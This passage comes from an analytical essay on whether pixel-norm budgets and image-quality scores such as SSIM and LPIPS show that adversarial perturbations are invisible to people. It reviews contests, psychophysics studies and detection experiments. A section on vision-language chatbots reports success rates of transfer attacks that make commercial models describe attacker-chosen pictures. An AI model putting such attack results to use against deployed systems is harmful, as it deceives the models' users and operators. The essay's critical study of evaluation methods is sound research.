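They also noticed that perturbations under the same L∞ limit, which restricts only the largest change to any pixel, can look quite different depending on the attack. The fast method adds noise at full strength everywhere and, at large sizes, makes the picture unrecognisable even to people. The iterative methods produce much finer perturbations that do not destroy the image.

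The experiments in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* used perturbation sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, up to the earlier limit. By the end of 2016, 4 and 8 were therefore in use on ImageNet as points in a series.

Mądry and colleagues adopted 8 steps for CIFAR-10 in 2017 and trained a classifier that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. They explained their use of the L∞ norm by citing Goodfellow and colleagues and noting that researchers had recently studied it as a natural notion for adversarial perturbations. This is a reason to limit the largest change to any value, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 8 steps rather than 4 or 12. They also released their trained networks and code, and challenged other researchers to break them. Anyone who tried, or who wanted to compare a new defence with the published 46%, had a practical reason to use the same budget.

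By then the budgets had moved between images of very different sizes. The classifier in the 2016 experiments takes photographs 299 pixels wide, while CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide. Two papers judge much larger perturbations differently on the two kinds of image. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* sets a second limit of 30 steps for CIFAR-10, because beyond that people would no longer recognise the object, and describes the example at 30 as already hard to recognise. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* uses 32 steps on ImageNet photographs. Its researchers chose that size to be noticeable on a screen yet small enough that a person with unlimited time would still name the object correctly. Both judgements could be right, because a person has far more detail to go on in the larger photograph.

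Contests then made the 2016 range a rule. Google's research group Google Brain organised a competition for the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference (now called NeurIPS), with budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps chosen by the organisers. The introduction to Kurakin and colleagues' account of the competition repeats word for word the 2016 paper's sentence about changes so subtle that an observer doesn't notice them. The organisers ranked attacks by how often they fooled the competing defences. Entrants gained nothing by using less than the full budget, so they had no incentive to make the changes hard to see.

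*CAAD 2018* (2018) describes a later contest with a similar range, from 4 to 16 steps. According to its account of the rules, the limit was meant to ensure that the distortions were "visually imperceptible". The upper limit was the same as in 2016, when the distortion was described as a small noise that people might or might not see.

Other researchers took the number from the contests. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) uses 16/255 for attacks that aim for any wrong label, and calls it the "competition distortion bound". For the harder task of producing one particular wrong label, it doubles the budget to 32/255 without comment, the size that the 2018 study of time-limited observers chose because people could notice it. The 2024 paper on printed attacks follows the 2016 experiment and uses its four sizes, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which it says "usually produce imperceptible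 perturbations in the physical world".

The ImageNet budget of 4/255 that RobustBench uses has less of a history than 8/255. In the 2016 experiments and the 2017 contest, 4 was one of several sizes that the researchers tried. The budgets did not come from comparing how well people see changes in large photographs and in thumbnails. For 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to both be thresholds of visibility, people would have to be twice as sensitive to changes in the large photographs, which may be true for some ways of displaying the images.

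This line of work gives no reason for the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 in L2. Szegedy and colleagues minimised L2 without setting an upper limit. The limits of Kurakin and colleagues, the contest rules and the main experiments of Mądry and colleagues all concern L∞, so even a perfect argument for 8/255 would not carry over to L2. If an attack spreads an L2 of 0.5 evenly over all 3,072 values in an image, each moves by about 2.3 steps, which sounds too small to notice. But an attacker can also concentrate the whole budget in a square of 4×4 pixels, where each of the 48 values can move by 0.5/√48, or about 18 steps. Brightening a square of mid-grey sky by that much would make it emit about a third more light than its surroundings.

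### Attacks on vision-language models

Researchers who attack vision-language models, the chatbots that accept images, have adopted the same budgets. M-Attack-V2, a recent example, describes adversarial attacks in its introduction as subtle perturbations that remain imperceptible to humans. The experiments follow the protocol of the previous version, M-Attack, with a default budget of 16 steps, and the clean images come from the 2017 contest. The researchers compared M-Attack-V2 with seven earlier methods, published between 2023 and 2026, under the same default budget.

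They also tested smaller budgets, and the results suggest why attackers prefer 16. The table gives the share of images that led the chatbot to describe the picture the attackers wanted, as judged by another language model.

| Budget | M-Attack on Grok 4.7 | M-Attack-V2 on Grok 4.7 | M-Attack on Gemini 3.8 Flash | M-Attack-V2 on Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 24% | 57% | 9% | 20% |
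| 8/255 | 75% | 98% | 47% | 69% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 100% | 88% | 94% |

In 2016, 4 steps were enough for an attacker who had full access to the classifier. The attacks in the M-Attack-V2 paper have no access to the internals of the commercial models, so the perturbation is computed on other networks in the hope that it carries over, which is much harder. The paper reports that at 4 steps every attack it tested, including its own, remains weak against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The attacks therefore need the larger budget to be strong, and a claim that perturbations of 4 steps are invisible would not cover them.

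The paper treats the budget as a measure of visibility in other ways too. Two columns of its main results table are headed "Imperceptibility", and they contain average L1 and L2 norms, which are calculated from pixel values. In the limitations section, the researchers state that an L∞ budget "controls" imperceptibility and that they checked this with a small human study, but as the previous section showed, participants could detect some of the changes at both 8 and 16 steps. The researchers also observe that when an attack succeeds, the perturbation tends to contain clearer shapes related to the target picture. Shapes are more likely than fine grain to catch a viewer's attention, and a limit on the largest pixel change does not prevent them.

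### The defence that a budget is only a convention

Researchers have a good reason to keep using 8/255 even if nobody can show that it is invisible, because they need a shared budget to compare their results. The budget doesn't have to reflect what a human observer can see, just as engineers can compare cars in a crash test at a standard speed without claiming that most accidents happen at that speed.

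The contest organisers explain why attacks and defences need a common test. When a researcher's new attack breaks a defence, the attack may be strong, or the researcher may have implemented the defence badly. When a new defence holds up, it may not have faced the right attack. The organisers therefore had independent teams build attacks and defences to be run against each other. They considered this less conclusive than a proof but closer to real security than defenders testing their own work. The comparison only works if every team is held to the same perturbation limit. Carlini and colleagues defend norm-bounded threat models on similar grounds.

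Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so a classifier's true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. If a classifier fails almost completely at 4/255, there is no need to test it at 8/255. A shared budget also saves work. For a larger comparison on 1,000 images at 16/255, the M-Attack-V2 researchers could use adversarial images that the developers of a rival method, FOA-Attack, had already released.

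I find no fault with this defence as long as researchers use the number only to rank classifiers that face the same attacks.

 

Researchers who compare attacks use a common budget so that no attack can win by making bigger changes than its rivals, but a limit on the largest change leaves plenty of room for that. With a budget of 16 steps out of 255, the M-Attack-V2 paper lists an average L1 norm of 0.054 for AnyAttack and 0.030 for M-Attack. If these are averages per pixel value on a 0–1 scale, as their size suggests, AnyAttack changes a typical value by about 14 steps and M-Attack by about 8. Participants in the same paper's comparison test picked out AnyAttack's images far more often.

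The size of an attack's lead can also depend on the budget. In the table above, M-Attack-V2 beats M-Attack by 33 percentage points on Grok 4.7 at 4 steps, but by only 5 points at 16 steps, where both attacks succeed almost every time. A paper that reported only the 16-step result would make the improvement look minor.

A more serious problem with defences is that developers can train a classifier for the same budget used to judge it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained with a single fixed ε became robust only to that value. They recommended drawing a new ε at random for each training image, between 0 and 16 steps. The contest organisers also warned that training on adversarial images tends to fit the particular changes allowed in training. A classifier that resists small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes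 large changes to the background, even if people can recognise the new image just as easily. A ranking at 8/255 may therefore partly reflect how closely each developer trained for that budget.

The convention also cannot support claims about people or security. Mądry and colleagues presented their method as a way to obtain a "concrete security guarantee", and the guarantee covers exactly the perturbations in the allowed set. Determining whether that set contains the changes a human inspector would miss requires evidence about inspectors, which researchers' agreement on the number 8 does not provide.

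Testing a classifier over a range of budgets avoids depending on a single number, but researchers still have to choose the maximum. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* uses a score that covers every size up to a chosen limit. The researchers set both limits, 16 and 30 steps, by their own judgement and supported them with example images.

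## Distance formulas and image-quality scores in place of observers

Some researchers conclude that people cannot see a perturbation because its size stays within a small budget or because the altered image gets a high image-quality score. Both measures use a formula to compare the altered image with the clean one, in place of an observer. Several groups have tested this inference by showing images to people.

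### One threshold for every kind of change

A single distance cut-off can separate visible from invisible changes to a photograph only if every pattern of change becomes noticeable to a typical observer at the same distance from the clean photograph. If noise becomes noticeable at a distance of 4 and a small tinted box at 35, a cut-off of 8 allows some visible noise and rules out some invisible boxes.

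Sen and colleagues turned this condition into a number, the condition number κ (kappa). For a given clean image and distance measure,

κ = (largest distance at which a change is just noticeable) / (smallest distance at which a change is just noticeable),

where the two distances come from comparing all directions of change. A perfect measure has a κ of 1. Changing the budget does not help a measure with a high κ, because κ does not depend on the budget.

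A researcher who only wants to guarantee invisibility can still set the budget below the smallest just noticeable distance. But if κ is 14, that budget excludes some invisible changes nearly 14 times as large, which an attacker can use.

### Measuring κ

Sen and colleagues estimated κ with three ImageNet photographs that often appear in papers on adversarial examples: a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299×299 pixels. For each photograph they prepared ten directions of change. Two came from attacks on the classifier Inception V3, one using the fast gradient sign method and one using projected gradient descent. The researchers designed the other eight themselves. In these, each key press moved the chosen values by one step, up if the value was below 128 and down otherwise. The eight directions changed:

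- one red value, either at the centre or at a random position (two directions);
- 288 values, arranged as scattered red dots, scattered dots in all three colours, red dots around the animal's eyes, or a central box of 8×12 pixels (four directions);
- all 30,603 values in a central square of 101×101 pixels;
- all 268,203 values in the picture.

Participants strengthened each change until the picture looked just noticeably different. For the eight designed directions, they could give up if they saw nothing after 128 steps. They gave up in 13% of all trials, and in about half of the trials with a single red value. Four extra trials checked attention with a photograph that stayed the same until step 20 and then became very noisy. The researchers recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 42 who stopped between steps 18 and 22 in all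 four checks.

For each direction, they took the median threshold among the participants who had not given up. Because this ignores the people who saw nothing, they also calculated the first quartile (the threshold that a quarter of participants had reached), giving everyone who gave up an infinite threshold.

| Distance measure | κ from medians, range over the three photographs | κ from first quartiles |
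|---|---|---|
| L2 | 90–143 | 46–163 |
| L3 (cube root of the sum of cubed changes) | 11–18 | 6–20 |
| L∞ | 14 | 17–24 |
| 1 − SSIM | 12,000–57,000 | 16,000–256,000 |
| L2 between features in Inception V3's last hidden layer | 381–683 | 329–704 |

None of the measures comes close to 1.

Sen and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of error with the common L∞ budget of 8 steps. On the cat photograph, the median participant did not notice the 8×12 box until it had changed by 35 steps, but Inception V3 labelled the cat a lynx from 20 steps onwards. Changes of 20 to 34 steps therefore fooled the classifier without the median participant noticing, and a defender who tests only changes of up to 8 steps would miss them. On the panda, participants noticed the fast-gradient perturbation at 4 steps, so the budget allows visible versions of one of the best-known attacks.

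### Objections to the experiment

The single-value directions are the weakest part of the design, because attackers rarely change just one colour value, and they also produce the largest κ figures. Moving all 268,203 values by some number of steps gives an L2 about 518 times as large as moving one value by the same number. The median participant noticed the whole-picture change on the panda at 9.5 steps, an L2 of about 4,920. A κ of 143 therefore requires a smallest just noticeable distance of about 34, which only a single-value change could produce. SSIM has a similar problem because it averages over the whole picture, so altering one value barely changes the score and the smallest distance is close to zero.

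*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, a longer account of the experiment by Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), reports medians that allow a fairer comparison. Participants noticed scattered dots in all three colours on the panda at 31 steps, an L2 of about 526, so without the single-value directions κ for L2 on this photograph is at least 9, instead of 143. On the macaw, they noticed the projected-gradient perturbation at an L2 of 1,049 and the whole-picture change at 4,402, about four times as large. For L∞, the ratio on the panda is still about 14 when single values are left out, because the median threshold was 57.5 steps for 288 scattered red values and 4 steps for fast-gradient noise.

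Two other results count against every Lp norm. In the cat image, participants noticed changes to 288 red values around the eyes at 37 steps, but noticed changes to the same number of scattered red values only at 62. At equal strength, these two changes have the same L1, L2, L3 and L∞ norms. In the panda image, participants noticed the change to the central square at 6 steps and the change to the whole picture at 9.5, although the second affects almost nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

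Three photographs are enough to refute the claim that one cut-off works for every change to every image, but they are too few to estimate κ for a typical photograph. Testing only ten directions can miss more extreme thresholds, which makes κ too low. Noise pushes κ up, because the largest of ten noisy medians divided by the smallest will be above 1 even for a perfect measure, though noise could hardly produce a ratio of 14.

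Participants could go back to the original at any time, which brings the task close to side-by-side discrimination. The panda's threshold of 4 steps therefore doesn't show that someone who had never seen the clean photograph would suspect anything. For the cat, access to the original strengthens the result, because people missed the box even when they could check. But the box grew by only one step at a time, and participants decided for themselves what counted as noticeable, so a forced-choice test might well find a threshold below 35. Participants' caution affects κ less, because if they wait twice as long in every direction, the factor of two cancels out.

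### Within the limit, but a different object

Sen and colleagues measured when people notice a change. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether limiting the norm of a perturbation ensures that people still give the image its original label. They recruited 399 people online and had each person label 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw clean images, another saw images altered to fool only a classifier, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well.

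For MNIST's handwritten digits, the researchers used L0, which counts the changed pixels, and one of them edited the misleading images by hand. For CIFAR-10, they used attacks with a fixed L2 or L∞ distance. They steered the attacks towards a high SSIM when the object was supposed to stay clear and towards a low SSIM otherwise. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

| Size of the change | Clean | Altered to fool only the classifier | Altered to mislead people too |
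|---|---|---|---|
| About 4–5% of pixels changed (L0, digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Perturbations with the same norm can therefore leave an object recognisable or turn it into something else, depending on where the changes fall. But these limits are much larger than those on today's leaderboards. An L2 of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's CIFAR-10 limit, and an L∞ of 0.1 is about 25/255, roughly three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues took the figure of 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had applied it to preprocessed images on a different scale. They acknowledge that misleading people may be impossible at lower limits, and stress that their results do not mean that published attacks are visible.

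### What SSIM and LPIPS calculate

Researchers who distrust norms usually turn to an image-quality metric. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images within a small sliding window, then averages the scores over all positions. Identical images score 1.

Unlike a norm, SSIM accounts for what surrounds a change. If an attack moves every value randomly up or down by 8 steps, a perfectly flat patch of sky scores about 0.48 with the usual constants, while a patch of foliage whose brightness has a standard deviation of 40 steps scores about 0.98. This fits the fact that texture hides noise. But if the sky fills 4% of the photograph and foliage fills the rest, the average is still 0.96, and a reader who sees only the average cannot tell that the noise in the sky may be obvious.

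The high-SSIM and low-SSIM versions in the Sharif experiment show that SSIM measures something that norms miss, but it also has serious failures. When Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of two actors in a photograph, the result had an SSIM of 0.95 with the original, while the original with uniform noise added scored 0.87. Slightly shifting or rotating a picture of a horse reduced the score to 0.36, though the two pictures look similar to a person.

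LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by running both through a network trained to classify photographs. It takes each image's activations at several layers, rescales them so that no layer dominates, and measures the distance between the two sets. Lower values mean greater similarity. The original version also weights the activations to match people's judgements of similarity, but some researchers leave the weights out. Values from the two versions are not on the same scale, so a cut-off for one can't be applied to the other.

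### Agreement with human ratings

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, tested 15 metrics and three norms on adversarial images. They altered 12 ImageNet photographs with six attacks at five strengths each, producing 360 images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people compared each altered image with the original beside it and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The researchers calculated how closely each measure's ranking of the images matched the ranking by average rating, with a score of 1 meaning perfect agreement.

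| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.973 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 0.958 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L∞ | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues concluded that norms are unsuitable and that quality metrics are a solid alternative. Their results support this for L∞, but L2 did better than SSIM, one of the quality metrics. L2 and PSNR tie because PSNR is the average squared change on a logarithmic scale, so the two always rank images of the same size identically. Reporting PSNR alongside an L2 norm therefore doesn't add a second kind of evidence. Neither measure depends on how the changes are arranged. If every value moves by 8 steps out of 255, PSNR is about 30 decibels whether the changes look like fine noise or spell a word across the sky in the image.

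The high correlations are also due in large part to the wide range of distortion in the images. The strongest fast-gradient setting was 200 times the weakest, and the ratings ran from imperceptible to very annoying. Almost any sensible formula will score heavy noise as worse than faint noise. To support a claim of invisibility, a metric has to separate changes that people can only just see from changes they cannot see at all, and a correlation across the whole scale is weak evidence that it can.

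### A budget measured in LPIPS

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the pixel norm in the threat model with LPIPS, so the attacker may make any change that keeps the LPIPS distance within a limit. To check that this limit tracks human vision, they showed people on Mechanical Turk pairs of photographs that were either identical or had one image altered. Each picture appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and participants said whether the two were the same or different. They tested seven attacks at three strengths and collected about 14,000 answers. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which is the false-alarm rate.

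| Attack | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 2, 4 and 8 steps | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 of 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 (0–1 scale) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Perceptual projected gradient descent, LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack, LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

The percentages are the shares of altered pairs that participants called different. If each answer reflects a single impression of change, the L∞ figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 at 2 steps, 0.5 at 4 steps and 1.5 at 8 steps. People could often see changes of 8 steps in these photographs, even with only a second for each picture. The attacks targeted classifiers that the researchers had trained to resist them, so the perturbations may look different from those that fool an ordinary network.

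Laidlaw and colleagues averaged LPIPS for each attack at each strength and compared the averages with the share of pairs that people called different. When LPIPS used the AlexNet network, the correlation was 0.94, higher than for L2 or SSIM. This is good evidence that LPIPS can rank attacks by average visibility, but not that it can identify the individual images in which people see a change, because each average covers about 130 pairs.

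Changes within the same LPIPS limit can differ widely in how visible they are. At a limit of 0.5, participants called 9% of pairs different for one of the two attacks that used LPIPS limits and 27% for the other, the Lagrangian attack. The gap could arise partly because the first attack often stopped short of the limit. It could also arise because the Lagrangian attack, which was much better at fooling classifiers, found changes to which LPIPS gives too little weight. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the Lagrangian attack reduced their most robust ImageNet classifier to 2.4% accuracy "while remaining imperceptible". They measured that accuracy at the limit of 0.5, where the participants' detection rate and their false-alarm rate of 4.1% give a d′ of about 1.1. Many of the changes were hard to see, but the participants as a group could clearly detect some of them.

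### Metrics near the limit of vision

A more direct test of a metric is whether it gives the same score to patterns that are equally hard to see. Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, ran this test on 34 metrics, using striped patterns whose human detection thresholds were known from earlier experiments. They made each pattern weaker or stronger than its threshold by fixed factors. A metric does well if its output tracks those factors regardless of the pattern, which is close to requiring that κ be 1. The table gives the alignment scores of six metrics, where 1 is the best possible.

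| Metric | Stripes on a plain background | Stripes over other stripes | Stripes over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| MS-SSIM (SSIM at several image scales) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| TOPIQ (a newer learned metric) | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ColorVideoVDP (built on a model of human vision) | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

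LPIPS does well when a texture hides the pattern and poorly on a plain background, where perturbations are easiest to see. SSIM is most sensitive to very fine stripes, but people see medium-width stripes best. An attacker who tries to keep SSIM high may therefore make coarser changes that people notice more easily. ColorVideoVDP has an advantage on plain backgrounds because its developers built it on the same model of human sensitivity that Hammou and colleagues used as the reference.

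These tests used simple stripes rather than adversarial perturbations, and the researchers had to assume a screen brightness and a viewing distance. The results show which visual effects a metric reproduces, but not how visible a given attack is.

### Scores in current papers

Researchers still infer invisibility from these scores. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two versions of an attack that makes detectors of AI-generated pictures fail. At the same strength, both versions have an SSIM of about 0.96, but one has an LPIPS of about 0.24 and the other about 0.38. The paper describes the version with the lower LPIPS as "reasonably imperceptible" and the other as more apparent. SSIM alone would not have distinguished them. The paper also notes that JPEG compression gets lower LPIPS values than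 the attack despite adding significant artefacts, so an image with a low LPIPS can still be visibly damaged.

*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) warns that quality scores can disagree about adversarial images and that attackers can optimise against the scores. A metric that matches human judgments of ordinary noise and blur may not match them for changes that an algorithm chose because the metric underrates how visible they are. The paper therefore reports nine scores, including PSNR, MS-SSIM, LPIPS and TOPIQ.

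Reporting nine scores makes it harder to hide a weakness that only one metric reveals, but it doesn't establish invisibility. The researcher needs a cut-off for each score, and experiments with people have not produced cut-offs that hold across attacks. Requiring a good result on every score can also wrongly exclude more images. As Sharif and colleagues point out, if each condition excludes some images that look unchanged to people, combining the conditions excludes all of those images. Using a newer metric doesn't establish invisibility either. For attacks without a pixel budget, Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 metrics with human ratings image by image, and even TOPIQ, which tended to agree best, rarely reached a correlation above 0.3.

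## Detection experiments on norm-bounded perturbations

Instead of using a formula for visibility, researchers can show people the images and ask what they see. Several groups have done this for attacks that make small changes to pixel values, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, people caught more than 80% of the images in which an attack had changed pixel values by up to 8 steps out of 255. In another, they caught 27% at the same limit. A third group concluded that changes of 4 steps were indistinguishable, although participants had picked out the altered image in 35% of the pairs. Some of this disagreement is about what people can see, but much of it comes from how the researchers asked the question and what score they expected from someone who sees nothing.

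### Six experiments

Three of the experiments used single images. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Timothy Redgrave and Adam Czajka showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked whether each one contained a perturbation. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, the M-Attack-V2 paper, reports an experiment that asked the same question about photographs from the 2017 contest. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) tested four attacks to find out whether people could post pictures of themselves that a face-recognition system would fail to match. The attacks relied only on the system's output for the images sent to it. Online workers then judged whether each face was digitally altered, with "could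 not tell" as a third answer.

In the other three experiments, participants saw the original image beside the altered one. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* describes a way to perturb photographs of a face so that an image generator cannot learn the person's likeness. In its experiment, 26 volunteers tried to say which photograph in each pair was the altered one. Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, attacked programs that locate a person's joints in a photograph, and had 36 people rate how different the altered version looked. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, showed 35 people each pair for five seconds, then asked whether the two images were identical.

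| Study | Images | People | Answers on offer | Limits, in steps of 255 | Expected result if people see nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | birds, 224×224 pixels | 330 | altered or not | 1, 2, 4, 8 | equal rates of "altered" for altered and clean images |
| M-Attack-V2 paper | 2017 contest photographs | 10 groups | altered or clean | 8, 16 | equal rates of "altered" for altered and clean images |
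| Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues | cropped faces | 110 per attack | altered, not altered, could not tell | 10 to 50 (scale not stated) | no fixed score |
| Face-protection study | high-resolution faces | 26 | first, second, both the same | 4, 8, 16 | 0% correct if they answer "both the same" |
| Shah and colleagues | photographs for pose estimation | 36 | not perceptible, perceptible, annoying | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | every pair rated "not perceptible" |
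| Göpfert and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | 35 | identical or different | no effective limit | "identical" as often as for identical pairs |

None of the six experiments was a forced-choice test with a known guessing rate. Only the M-Attack-V2 paper reports both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which are needed to calculate sensitivity (d′) directly. For the other studies, one can only work out a range for d′ from the reported results.

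### Catching altered images and suspecting clean ones

Redgrave and Czajka's participants identified over 80% of images altered at 8/255 and more than half of those altered at 4/255, but almost always missed the smallest changes. The 80% means little without the false-alarm rate, which the researchers give only as a point on a graph. Four of every five images in the survey were perturbed, so a participant who answered "altered" every time would have caught all of them and been right on 80% of the survey.

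Their results for the smallest changes limit how high that rate can be. Participants did not know which images were clean and which had changed by a single step, so they had to apply the same standard to both. If they rarely called the faintly altered images altered, they should have called the clean ones altered no more often. Suppose, generously, that they said "altered" for 25% of the images at 1/255. The false-alarm rate is then at most about 25%, and d′ at 8/255 is at least

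z(0.80) − z(0.25) = 0.84 + 0.67 ≈ 1.5.

At 4/255, where participants caught more than half, the same reasoning gives a d′ of at least 0.7.

Redgrave and Czajka suggest that changes as large as 8/255 may be "too easily noticed to be considered truly successful adversarial attacks". Their evidence supports this for people who have just seen examples and who see each bird five times, but it is weaker for someone who comes across one such picture without warning. Their result for small changes is more persuasive, because participants missed those changes despite these advantages. Two ordinary networks in their study correctly labelled 74% and 77% of clean bird photographs, but their accuracy fell below 0.2% at 1/255. An attacker facing an undefended network therefore doesn't need a change that people commonly notice.

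People who miss most altered images may still be able to see the change. If they flag 15% of the images altered at 1/255 and 5% of the clean ones, their sensitivity (d′) is 0.6, which is modest but above chance.

The M-Attack-V2 participants were much more cautious about calling an image altered. By the share of altered images caught at 8 steps, Redgrave and Czajka's birds seem about three times as easy to spot. Measured by d′, the gap shrinks to at least 1.5 against 0.9, or about 86% against 73% correct in a forced choice. That gap is still substantial, but the participants' caution explains a good part of the difference in the raw figures.

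M-Attack-V2 concludes that 58% of its altered images pass a human check, and there is a practical case for this reading. Suppose a moderator reviews 100,000 uploads, of which 100 contain a perturbation, and performs exactly as the participants did at 16 steps. The moderator catches 42 altered images and wrongly flags about 2,000 clean ones. A more suspicious moderator would catch more attacks but raise too many false alarms to handle, so real moderators probably have to be cautious about flagging images, and many altered ones would get past them. But this argument is about a moderator's workload and can hold even for changes that people see quite well, so it doesn't justify the word "imperceptible".

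### Average ratings and a bell curve

Shah and colleagues asked people to rate each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that did not annoy them, and 3 if the difference annoyed them. They report the average rating for each limit. To estimate how often a random person would notice a change, they assumed the ratings followed a bell curve.

The average rating m is enough to bound the share of ratings that report a visible difference. A rating of 2 is one point above the minimum of 1, and a rating of 3 is two points above it. The share is therefore at least (m − 1)/2, if all of those ratings are 3, and at most m − 1 (capped at 100%), if all of them are 2.

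| Limit | Average rating | Share who saw a difference, from the average | Share from the bell-curve model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 7–14% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 8–15% | 1% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 22–44% | 17% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 48–96% | 48% |
| 16 | 2.54 | 77–100% | 78% |
| 32 | 2.86 | 93–100% | 98% |

At 1, 2 and 4 steps, the modelled share of ratings reporting a visible difference is lower than any set of ratings with the same average could produce. At 8 steps it is at the bottom of the possible range, which would require nearly half the ratings to be "annoying" and the rest "not perceptible". But the same model puts only about 10% of ratings at "annoying", in which case around 86% must have reported a visible difference. A bell curve fits a three-point scale badly when most answers are at one end, and here the error made the perturbations look less visible than they were.

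The researchers note that an attack with a limit of 8 badly degrades the performance of every model they tested, and they conclude only that changes too slight to annoy anybody can fool a network. The average rating of 1.96 fits that conclusion, since it is almost exactly the rating for "I can see it, but it doesn't bother me".

The design has no identical pairs, so the false-alarm rate, meaning how often participants would report a difference between identical images, is unknown. The ratings at 1 step can again provide an upper limit. If participants reported a difference in at most 14% of those ratings, the false-alarm rate should be no higher than that, and d′ is at least 0.3 at 4 steps, 1.0 at 8 and 1.8 at 16. However, the original was always on the left, so participants who realised that the right-hand image was always the altered one may have reported differences they merely expected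 to find.

### The answer "both are the same"

In the face-protection study, the 26 volunteers gave 780 answers for each limit. They saw each pair side by side and answered "Which image is perturbed?" with "first", "second" or "both images are the same". They chose the altered image 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. The researchers took the 35% as proof that the images were indistinguishable, since random guessing among three answers is right a third of the time.

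Every pair consisted of an original image and an altered version, so "both images are the same" was never the right answer. A volunteer who saw no difference and said so would have scored 0%. Random clicking would produce about 33%, but volunteers who saw no difference were unlikely to click at random when they could answer that the images were the same. Honest volunteers who saw no difference should therefore have scored close to zero, well below 35%.

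The researchers do not break down the wrong answers, and the breakdown matters a lot. Each of the three invented rows below would give a score of 35%.

| Altered image chosen | Clean image chosen | "Both the same" | Right, among those who chose one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 32% | 33% | 52% |
| 35% | 20% | 45% | 64% |
| 35% | 5% | 60% | 88% |

People are practically guessing in the first row, while in the last row a minority see the change clearly and most of the others honestly report seeing no difference.

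The third answer, "both images are the same", would also explain the paper's negative "Z-score" at 4/255, which seems to mean that volunteers did worse than guessing between two images. People who chose it would have been right about half the time if they had been forced to pick one of the two.

A rough estimate of the forced-choice result assumes that everyone who answered "both the same" would otherwise have picked a side at random. Half of them would have been right, so the score would rise by half of the "same" share. Depending on the size of that share, the volunteers would have scored between 50% and 68% at 4/255 (d′ of 0 to 0.6), between 61% and 80% at 8/255 (0.4 to 1.2) and between 88% and 94% at 16/255 (1.7 to 2.2). The data at 4/255 are therefore compatible with both complete invisibility and a fair ability to see the change.

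Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues showed workers single faces and offered "could not tell" as an answer, which raises a similar problem. Eleven workers judged each face, and the researchers measured how often the label most workers chose was correct across 100 faces, some clean and some altered. At a perturbation limit of 12, this accuracy was 47% for the NES attack and 42% for the Bandits attack, which the researchers described as indistinguishable from random guessing at 50%. At a limit of 16, it was 64% for NES and 60% for Bandits.

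A face counts as a mistake whenever "could not tell" wins the vote, so a group that can't see the change may score well below 50%. The score also combines clean and altered faces, which hides the false-alarm rate. With only 100 faces, a measured 47% is compatible with a true figure from about 37% to 57%. The researchers' scores for NES were 64% at a limit of 16, 61% at 18 and 60% at 20, and differences of that size are probably noise.

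The vote also makes changes look more visible than they are to any one person, so the group's score is not the chance that one viewer will notice them. If all the faces were equally hard and every worker chose between two answers independently, a group that was right on 64% of faces would consist of people who were each right only about 55% of the time. A group score of 95% would require individuals who were right about 73% of the time. These conversions are loose because real faces vary in difficulty.

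### "Identical" compared with what?

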